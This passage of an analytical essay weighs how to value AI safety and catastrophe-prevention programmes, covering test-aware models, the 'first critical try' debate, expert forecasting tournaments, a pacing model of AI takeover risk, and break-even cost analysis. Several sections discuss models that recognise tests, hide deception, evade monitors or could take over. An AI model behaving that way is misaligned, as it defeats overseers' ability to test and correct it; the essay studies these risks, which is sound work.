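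On these assumptions, an increase of that size is far too small to explain a 97% fall, from 13% to 0.4%. So the training probably changed the model's behaviour to some extent. This is only limited reassurance, because a model might recognise a test without writing that down, and researchers who read its reasoning would then undercount how often it recognises tests.

In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any method that increased awareness of tests. This is sensible, but it depends on measuring awareness correctly. Researchers can also make tests more realistic, or study a model's internal calculations instead of its behaviour. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?* that many researchers doubt that behaviour alone can ever provide the guarantees safety requires, especially for more autonomous systems.

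The difficulty is worse for catastrophic behaviour. A model that would seize control only if it could succeed has no reason to try in a test environment. Researchers can't give it a real opportunity to see what it would do, and more capable models are more likely to detect a fake one.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that this difficulty makes AI catastrophe a one-shot problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide AI development into the time before any system could kill everyone and the time after. People can survive failures in the first period and learn from them, but a failure in the second is fatal. Researchers have to develop all their methods in the first period and rely on them in the second, when conditions will differ crucially because a misaligned system could defeat humanity.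 Yudkowsky had earlier called this getting alignment right on the "first critical try". He and Soares compare it to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

In his 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he denied that researchers can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He expects smaller failures of a similar kind to come first. An AI system that could deceive its developers and take over the world would probably have predecessors that deceived their developers about something minor, and researchers could use those cases to find out which methods work.

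Both sides therefore agree that nobody would learn from the final failure. They disagree about how much the earlier ones resemble it.

Supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that companies learn only from the failures they notice. If developers keep training models until the tests no longer find deception, they may remove the clumsy kind and leave the kind that tests miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a related danger for companies that let AI agents do alignment research. Even agents that are not trying to sabotage the work may make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The company would then release an unsafe successor, wrongly believing it had solved the problem. If the research had obviously failed, the company would at least know not to release the model.

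Christiano's side has the partial answer that researchers can test their ability to notice failures. They can simulate a model that tries to evade a monitor and count how often the monitor detects it, although a more capable model might still evade detection.

Earlier failures are also useful only if people can learn from them in time. Chen and colleagues note that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training, while harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Testing 150 methods one after another takes about three days at half an hour each, but 450 days at three days each. They worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

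### Evidence for each side

The dispute is partly about observable facts. Christiano's view gains support whenever somebody uses weaker models to predict a failure before it appears in a stronger one, or when a method developed on weaker models keeps working on stronger ones without changes. Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster to predict the failures of each generation of models using information from the previous one. Researchers could test such forecasts on past generations to see how often they are right.

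Some evidence of the second kind already exists, since their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on a test covering all ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The Hugging Face break-in also fits Christiano's expectation that smaller failures would come first, although OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs.

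Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if serious failures appeared suddenly in stronger models with no milder version in weaker ones, if methods that had worked for several generations abruptly stopped working, or if the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in ordinary use widened as models became more capable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring.

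Evidence for Christiano's view accumulates slowly. If a method works on ten successive generations of models and the eleventh is a similar case, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of failure still extends to 26%. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the first model able to kill everyone is not a similar case. If they are right, ten successes set no limit on the chance of failure. A sudden failure would be more informative than another success, provided it happened in a model too weak to take over.

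### Trust in surrogates on each view

The disagreement can change the estimated averted burden enormously. Suppose that a training method removes 85% of measured deception, that the baseline risk of a catastrophe killing 8 billion people is 10%, and that all of this risk comes from deception. Let c be the chance that the full improvement carries over to the first model able to cause the catastrophe, and h the chance that the method backfires and doubles the risk. Otherwise it has no effect. The expected share of the risk removed is

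0.85 × c − h

Someone persuaded by Christiano might set c at 70% and h at 2%. The method then removes 57.5% of the risk and averts 460 million expected deaths. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares might set c at 5% and h at 10%, perhaps because they think the training mostly teaches models to hide deception. The method then increases the risk by 5.75% and adds 46 million expected deaths. The two evaluators can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the method is worth having.

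These values of c and h are invented, and neither side has the data to calculate them. But the arrhythmia trial is a good reason not to set h at zero just because a method was designed to help.

On Christiano's view, an evaluator can put moderate trust in surrogates for the next generation of models, as long as researchers keep checking them against failures in real use. Such failures are common enough to count, so a company could find out whether models that score better on a deception benchmark also deceive fewer customers. The evaluator should trust surrogates less for models several generations ahead.

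On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, surrogates are useful mainly for rejecting methods. A method that can't stop a present model from lying probably won't stop a much more capable one, but success on the present model is only weak evidence that the method would work on the more capable one. Fleming and DeMets recommend a similar use in medicine. They would use surrogates to choose which drugs deserve a full trial and then count deaths in that trial, but for an AI system able to kill everyone, the full trial would be its release.

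## Expert probability judgements

Nobody has data on how well a safety method that works on present AI models would work on a model able to kill everyone. Evaluators who need a number for this, or for the baseline risk, can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists. Typically, several specialists each give a probability with their reasons, discuss their differences and then revise their answers. Jackson and colleagues point out that people have used expert judgement in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies. But elicitation takes a lot of time and usually needs an experienced facilitator to limit bias, and experts struggle when they have no earlier data to calibrate their answers on.

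The evaluator then has to combine the experts' answers, and for rare events the choice of method matters a lot. If three experts put a risk at 0.1%, 1% and 30%, the median is 1% and the average is 10.4%. For a programme that removes a fixed share of the risk, using the average instead of the median raises the estimate of lives saved about tenfold.

### Scoring a forecast

On ordinary questions, forecasters can measure their accuracy by scoring their forecasts against outcomes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a score closer to zero is better. Under both, forecasters score best on average by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone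 who believes an event has a 10% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.09 if she says 10%, and 0.10 if she says 0% or 20%.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes stops working when the event is human extinction. A forecaster who said 0% can't be penalized if everyone dies, and the lowest forecast gets the best score if people survive. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore answer zero whatever she believed.

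Honest forecasts would be almost as hard to tell apart. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who started with even odds between the two forecasts would be only 50.7% confident in the second.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

These two figures come from the most elaborate attempt so far to elicit such probabilities. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts in fields related to existential risk. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants spent four months in four stages of discussion. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

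In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor report the spread of probability estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A programme that removes a tenth of the risk would avert 24 million expected deaths by the AI experts' median estimate, 96 million by their upper-quartile estimate, and 3 million by the superforecasters' median estimate.

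Months of argument did little to reduce the disagreement between the groups. Although participants could earn money by persuading others, FRI's report on the tournament says that "few minds were changed", even among the most active. In a follow-up study, FRI found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

FRI also wanted to know whether people who forecast well in the short term make different long-term forecasts from people who forecast less well. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI reports that superforecasters and experts did about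 equally well overall.

The overall record therefore gives an evaluator no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who took the numbers seriously to use the superforecasters' estimates, because trained forecasters had done better than specialists in earlier research, but they did not do better in this tournament.

Both groups seem to have underestimated progress in AI. According to a second-hand summary on Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, and experts gave 24.6%. This is only weak evidence that the experts forecast better, because the figures leave out advances that were expected but didn't happen, so someone who had confidently predicted every possible advance would have scored 100%.

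Misjudging how fast AI will advance need not change an estimate of extinction much either. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by multiplying a 50% chance of extremely powerful AI by a 0.76% chance that it would kill everyone. If she becomes certain that powerful AI is coming, her estimate only doubles to 0.76%, a quarter of the AI experts' median. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how likely powerful AI is to kill everyone, which no benchmark result can test.

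### Reciprocal scoring

FRI could not check forecasts about 2100 against outcomes, so for the long-term questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. If careful work brings everyone closer to the truth, forecasters can best predict other careful people's answers by working carefully themselves.

Researchers have tested this method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Such tests can show that the method motivates forecasters to make an effort when there is evidence to find, but not that this effort makes their estimates of extinction risk more accurate. If every forecaster said 3%, they would all get perfect scores even if the true risk were 0.01%.

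The method also assumes that forecasters have no easier way to guess each other's answers. FRI published the medians from the first tournament, so they now have one. A superforecaster who privately puts the risk at 0.01% might now score better by answering something near 0.38%. If the answers in a second tournament clustered more tightly around the old medians, nobody could tell whether the participants had found better evidence or had relied on the published figures.

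### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

An expert can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by induction from past cases, but some researchers think no reference class is close enough. She can also deduce the probability from a theory, as scientists partly do for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it has to match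 the brain, but this has no bearing on whether people would lose control of it.

Finally, a forecaster can offer a subjective judgement and point to her track record. But few people would believe a successful election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on.

Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the reasons tournament participants gave. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by trying to cool the Earth, because computers run faster in the cold. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave people alone. They see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think a superforecaster's is worth more than anybody else's.

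Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom should bear the burden of proof. That rule is reasonable for a government but doesn't suit an evaluator, for whom giving a programme too little credit is as much a mistake as giving it too much. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this judgement has no reference class either.

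Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates can be inflated when people are very unsure. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 3.4%, although two of the three values are far lower. For averted burden, however, the average is the right number, because expected deaths are proportional to it.

### The hundred million forecasts

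Narayanan and Kapoor claim that nobody could detect a forecaster who always overestimates small risks. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability, but the first always reports it, while the second never reports less than 1%. They calculate that the first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

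The number of forecasts needed is roughly

2.7 × variance of the difference between their scores / (average advantage per forecast)²

The advantage is tiny because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Under the Brier score, it averages 0.01³/3, or about 3 in 10 million. The variance is about 0.08, nearly all of it from luck on the other 99% of questions, so the better forecaster would need about 2 trillion forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's shortcut leaves out constant factors, and including them raises the figure for the logarithmic score from a hundred million to about 2 billion.

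But the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, so most of the luck cancels out.

| | Different questions | The same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | About 2 billion | About 110,000 |
| Brier score | About 2 trillion | About 80,000 |

A tester doesn't need all 100,000 questions, because only about 1,000 of them have a true probability below 1% and she can skip the rest. The forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% expects ten of these 1,000 events to happen, but on average only five do.

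Larger overestimates are easier to detect. If a forecaster assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were correct, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that such overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong for ordinary rare events. But it holds for extinction, because nobody can collect 300 extinction questions, and a forecaster who is accurate about rare weather or diseases might still be very wrong about AI.

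### The case for stating numbers

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a probability still rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that one reader might take to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. Numbers don't prevent every misunderstanding, though. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use "techno-optimist" for a number about a thousand times lower.

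People can also use numerical probabilities to check whether their beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will help attackers shut down a national power grid, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000. These answers are inconsistent, because 1% of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times her original estimate. If she had only said "very unlikely" each time, no one would have noticed the inconsistency.

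Forecasts of unusual events can be useful too. In mid-December 2021, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded 13 days later. But that question was resolved within weeks, and the users had practised on many other questions whose outcomes became known.

For an evaluator, the argument for stating probabilities as numbers is convincing within limits. Two people who give probabilities of 3% and 0.38%, and split each into steps, can find the step they disagree about, even if neither can show that their own number is right.

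### From a forecast to a baseline

Even if the AI experts' 3% were right, it could not serve as the baseline for an averted-burden calculation, because people asked for a plain forecast try to predict the future they expect, including any safety work they think will happen. The forecast would be 3% whether that work halves a baseline risk of 6%, averting 3 percentage points, or has no effect on a baseline risk of 3%, averting none.

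A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this problem was worse for AI than for other risks. Scientists can estimate a baseline risk for asteroids by leaving out everything people might do to deflect them. But without human activity, there would be no AI and so no risk from it. Companies also try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that do what they are told, so it is hard to separate the work of a safety programme from work that would have happened anyway.

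An evaluator can ask experts to estimate the risk with and without a programme. This gives her both numbers she needs, but she then depends on their opinion of the programme as well as of the danger.

### Gan's model of pacing AI development

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much can depend on that opinion. The paper examines proposals to slow AI development so that safety researchers have more time. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI and safety research. The danger at any moment is

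hazard per month = (danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. To calculate what extra time is worth, Gan needs to know how much a month of research adds to S. Gan calls this the productivity of safety research and says nobody has measured it in units of hazard.

Gan takes the missing value from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). In it, independent assessors consider the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. They judge that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a government cap on the risk each company could take would lower that chance to about 40%. The AI Futures Project says it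 is highly uncertain and gives these figures only "for the sake of example".

Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause in which safety research continues at its usual level. A probability P corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(1 − P), which is 1.386 for 75% and 0.511 for 40%. If σ is the monthly increase in S, and we ignore the small risk during the pause itself, then

1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511, which gives σ ≈ 0.083

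Including the risk during the pause raises σ to 0.086, so each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. This figure comes from spreading the difference between 75% and 40% over 12 months, not from any observation of safety research. If the AI Futures Project had written 60% instead of 40%, the same method would have given 3.6% a month.

Gan then applies the fitted value to a different plan. The company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of that power to keep to the path and can use the rest for safety research. Gan's headline result is an 8% chance of catastrophe under this plan, compared with 75% at full speed.

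The 8% applies if the productivity of safety research is 0.69 times the fitted value, the lowest level at which the plan stays under Gan's limit on monthly hazard. The 75% applies if productivity equals the fitted value. The table uses the same productivity for both columns and holds fixed how dangerous each model is before any safety research. Gan reports most of these figures, but the 88%, 21% and 67% are calculated from Gan's equations.

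| Productivity compared with the fitted value | Risk at full speed | Risk with a year of safety research first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 2% |
| 0.69 | 88% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 67% |

The plan leaves a 2% risk if safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's example assumes, and 67% if it is a quarter as productive. The model also assumes that safety research never backfires, for example by teaching AIs to hide deception.

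Whether another policy helps at all depends on how productive safety research is. Gan simulates a limit on monthly hazard, with the company slowing down whenever it would exceed the limit. At the fitted productivity, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 64.5%. At a quarter of that productivity, with the full-speed risk held at 75%, the limit raises the chance to 95%, because the company slows down so much that it falls more than four years behind schedule and the risk from running its models accumulates over the extra time.

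Gan acknowledges all this and describes the numbers as judgements, not estimates. The model is still useful for working out what a promise would require. For example, the final AI system starts about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve its hazard nearly six times. Even at the fitted productivity, and with all computing power devoted to safety, that would take 17 months. A regulator who promises to finish sooner must believe that research is more productive, or the system less dangerous, than in the example.

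### Beliefs about the danger and about the remedy

Gan also tried lower starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, assuming that the pause removes the same proportion of the hazard. The productivity needed to meet both the risk limit and the deadline did not change. A policy's absolute benefit, however, does depend on the starting risk. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The policy removes about half of the total hazard in both cases, but it lowers the risk by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second.

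The same thing happens whenever an evaluator asks experts to estimate the risk with and without a programme. Suppose she asks three of them about a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people.

| | Risk without the programme | Risk with it | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 5% | 400 million |
| Expert B | 10% | 9.9% | 8 million |
| Expert C | 0.1% | 0.05% | 4 million |

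A and B agree about the danger but not about whether the programme works. A and C agree that the programme halves the risk. B and C give fairly similar totals for different reasons. An evaluator who reports only the average, 137 million, hides all of this, and A's estimate accounts for nearly all of that average. If A also works on the programme, the evaluation is mostly A's opinion of their own work.

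Small errors matter more in a difference than in a single estimate. If an expert rounds to the nearest percentage point, answers of 10% without the programme and 9% with it could mean that the programme reduces the risk by anything from almost nothing to almost two percentage points. Asking for the relative reduction directly would help, as would getting the baseline from people with no stake in the programme.

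An evaluator can test part of an expert's judgement about an intervention's effect. She can ask experts how much a new training method will reduce deception in the next generation of models, then score their answers against the test results. After enough questions like this, she would know whose predictions about such measurements to trust. But she would still need a judgement of how much the predicted fall in deception would lower the probability of catastrophe, which she could not score.

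## Break-even calculations when the probability is unknown

Experts can disagree a hundredfold about how many deaths a programme would avert, and nothing that happens later will show who was right. An evaluator can partly get around this by starting with the cost. She works out how large a risk reduction the programme would need to repay its cost, then judges whether it could plausibly achieve that much. This is break-even analysis:

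break-even risk reduction = cost of the programme / loss if the catastrophe happens

Suppose a government spends $10 billion on research to prevent a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million Americans, and it values each life at $10 million. The loss would be $3.3 quadrillion, so the research breaks even if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by about 3 in a million ($10 billion divided by $3.3 quadrillion).

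The $10 million comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies mostly estimate this value from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, and the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. Nobody could pay $3.3 quadrillion, which is about 100 times what the American economy produces in a year. But the research costs about $30 per American, and at $10 million per life, people would pay $30 to cut their own chance of dying by 3 in a million.

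Whether 3 in a million is plausible depends on the baseline.

| Baseline risk | Share of the risk the research must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in a million | Impossible, since the whole risk is too small |

Two people who put the risk at 10% and 1% can therefore both support the research without settling their disagreement. Someone who puts it at 1 in a million should oppose it, however good the researchers are.

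### Attacks on the United States

Break-even analysis works well for harms that happen often. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) estimated that the increase in domestic security after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 cost the United States more than $1 trillion over the following decade, including costs such as airport delays. They thought the right question was whether the extra safety was worth the money, not whether people were safer, since even one guard at one door makes people slightly safer.

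By 2009, federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more than before the attacks. In an article for Nieman Watchdog, Mueller and Stewart assumed that this extra money removed 45% of the risk, on top of the 50% that earlier measures had already removed. For attacks that each do $100 million of damage, roughly what a failed car bomb in Times Square might have done in 2010, the break-even number is

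$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

That is more than four a day. If each attack did $1 billion of damage, the number would be 167, or nearly one every two days.

Nobody knows how many attacks the spending deterred, but the number that succeeded suggests that it did not break even. The calculation assumes that security measures stop 95% of attacks, so if terrorists would otherwise have carried out 1,667 successful attacks a year, about 83 would still have succeeded. The country had far fewer. The assumptions also make break-even easier to reach. Adding private security and the other costs that Mueller and Stewart counted for 2009 raises the total to $132 billion and the break-even number to about 2,900 attacks a year.

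The result is much less clear for a rarer and larger attack. Suppose a nuclear bomb in a city would do $5 trillion of damage. The same $75 billion would then break even if, without any security measures, terrorists would set off one such bomb every 30 years. With measures that stop 95% of attempts, a bomb would go off about once in 600 years, so decades without one would be little evidence against the spending.

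Mueller and Stewart object that officials who justify security budgets this way dwell on a nuclear bomb in Manhattan but spend most of the money on much smaller threats, such as bombs set off by individual amateurs. An evaluator who uses the $5 trillion loss should therefore count only the spending that makes a nuclear attack less likely, and its effect on that risk. Mueller and Stewart also reject the claim that risk analysis breaks down when a huge loss is multiplied by a tiny probability. They argue that the method still works and that the difficulty is using its results to make decisions.

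### Thresholds that nearly every programme meets

For the largest losses, that difficulty is severe. A $1 million conference on preventing the catastrophe that would kill all Americans breaks even if it reduces the probability by only 3 in 10 billion. Nobody can tell a conference that does this from one that does nothing. If the government also counts the other 7.7 billion people at $10 million each, the threshold falls to about 1 in 80 billion.

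Break-even analysis also can't rank the programmes that pass. Suppose three programmes cost $10 billion each and reduce the risk by 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. All of them pass, although the best is worth 100 times as much as the worst. A government that can afford only one still has to estimate the reductions.

Ranking programmes by relative risk does not solve this. Mueller and Stewart criticise the Department of Homeland Security for ranking targets without first estimating how large the risks were. They point out that New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to be hit by a tsunami, but that this is no reason to spend a lot of money protecting New York from tsunamis.

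A programme with a low break-even threshold could also make things worse. Suppose a programme will change the risk by 1 in 100,000, but nobody is sure in which direction. If it has a 51% chance of lowering the risk and a 49% chance of raising it, the expected reduction is only 0.2 in a million, well short of the 3 in a million it needs to break even. To reach that threshold, it must have at least a 65% chance of lowering the risk. For AI safety research that might teach models to hide deception, deciding whether it is more likely to help than harm could be harder than deciding whether a 3-in-a-million reduction is plausible.

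### Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a set of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The measures include prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect the set to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

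Shulman and Thornley count only American lives. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of Americans, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, these are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. Discounting the benefits by 7% a year leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

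| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a global catastrophe in the decade | 1.85% | Mostly Ord's judgement |
| Reduction from the measures | 0.1 percentage points | Shulman and Thornley's judgement |
| Cost | Under $400 billion | Published budgets for most items, rough guesses for nuclear and AI work |
| Value of a life | $7 million | Low end of an official range |
| Discount rate | 7% a year | Highest official rate |

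The 1.85% serves only to make a reduction of 0.1 percentage points believable, and doesn't enter the calculation of benefits. To defend that reduction, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, which differ wherever we are uncertain about our own. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this "a low bar".

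On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, the measures break even if they reduce the decade's risk by about 0.062 percentage points, or 3.3% of the total. That seems achievable if the risk is 1.85%. If the risk is ten times lower, the measures have to remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1, but that would mean removing more than a quarter of the 1.85%.

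The threshold is high enough to be informative partly because they leave out future generations. They argue that if governments treated the loss of all future people as an overwhelming harm, they would have to spend extreme amounts today on minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Some programmes fail when the calculation counts only benefits to Americans alive today. For example, the United States should not pay $1 trillion by itself to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, although a group of countries might reasonably share the cost.

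The measures also differ greatly in cost. About $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs is for preventing pandemics, while AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, so the whole set could pass even if the AI work achieved nothing. To pass on its own, the AI work would need to reduce the risk by about 15 in a million, given Shulman and Thornley's cautious values for lives and discounting.

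They have a better argument for the pandemic measures, which relies on a base rate. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and say that pandemics this bad happen about once a century. If the measures cut the annual risk of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8%, they are worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they cost. The size of that cut is still a judgement, but nobody has to estimate the probability of an unprecedented pandemic. There is no comparable argument for the measures against nuclear war and AI disasters.

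### The dismal theorem

If the expected loss is infinite, the break-even threshold falls to zero. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this could happen with climate change, in a result he called the dismal theorem. The theorem requires a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. It also requires that losses hurt more as people get poorer.

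Suppose that halving everyone's consumption does 1 unit of harm, halving it again does 2 more, and a third halving does 4 more. Suppose also that the first halving has a 1% chance of happening, and that the chance of reaching each further one is half as large. The expected harm is

(0.01 × 1) + (0.005 × 2) + (0.0025 × 4) + … = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + …

This sum grows without limit. If each further halving were a tenth as likely as the one before, the sum would converge to 0.0125. Weitzman's own version concerns how much people should give up now to have more in the future, but infinity arises in much the same way.

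Weitzman thought that tails are fat because people have too little data to know how much outcomes vary. For an unprecedented catastrophe they have no observations, and even a few observations would leave a fat tail. On a bell curve with a known average and spread, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If a scientist has to estimate both the average and the spread from five observations, the chance that the next one will be more than five estimated standard deviations above her estimated average is about 1 in 200.

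William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires a fat enough tail and harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Anyone who believed harm grows this way would have to pay any price to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, for example from an asteroid, and societies do not behave this way.

I find this reply convincing as an objection to infinite losses, but it leaves a practical problem. An evaluator can make the total finite by limiting the worst possible loss, but the answer then depends on that limit, as Weitzman pointed out. In the example, stopping after ten halvings gives an expected harm of 0.1, and stopping after 20 gives 0.2. She could not determine from any data where to stop. Counting deaths at a fixed value avoids infinity, because a catastrophe cannot kill more people than are alive,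 but it only raises the threshold from zero to a tiny number.

### Robust decision methods

Some people think catastrophes have no usable probabilities. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who say we can discuss catastrophes "only in terms of stories". Decision theorists call this lack of usable probabilities deep uncertainty.

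Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts test each plan under many different assumptions to find where it does badly. They then look for a plan that does acceptably across a wide range of assumptions, even if it is rarely the best.

Suppose a government can do nothing, spend $10 billion to remove 10% of a risk, or spend $1 trillion to remove 80% of it. As before, the catastrophe would cost $3.3 quadrillion. The table gives each plan's cost plus the remaining expected loss, in billions of dollars.

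| Baseline risk | Do nothing | Spend $10 billion | Spend $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 | 13 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 330 | 307 | 1,066 |
| 1 in 100 | 33,000 | 29,710 | 7,600 |

One common rule is to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, where a plan's regret is how much worse it does than the best plan for the same baseline. Spending $1 trillion is never more than about $1 trillion worse than the best plan, while each of the others could be more than $22 trillion worse, so analysts who follow this rule would spend $1 trillion. If they leave out the bottom row, they would spend $10 billion instead. They don't have to choose a single probability, but they still have to decide which probabilities to take seriously, and that decision determines the result.

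Phillips-Robins rejects deep uncertainty as a guide to policy, partly because of the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people's choices imply probabilities even when they refuse to state any. In the example, spending $1 trillion is better than spending $10 billion only if the baseline probability is above about 1 in 2,300, so a minister who chooses to spend $1 trillion is acting as if she believed it was.

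Robust methods are more useful when the government can change course. It might start with the $10 billion plan and decide in advance which warning signs would justify the larger one. This works only if smaller failures come before the catastrophe and somebody acts on them. Analysts can also look for measures that would be useful even if the catastrophe never happened. For example, pandemic prevention might stop another COVID-19, and better containment of AI agents might prevent ordinary security breaches.

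### American guidance on unquantified benefits

American agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued it in 2003 and replaced it with a new version in 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one. The White House list of memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, includes no later change, so the 2003 version appears to still be in force.

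Under the 2003 circular, an agency that cannot put a value on an important benefit should use break-even analysis to work out how small the benefit could be before the regulation stopped being worth its cost. The agency should also describe the benefit and explain why it matters.

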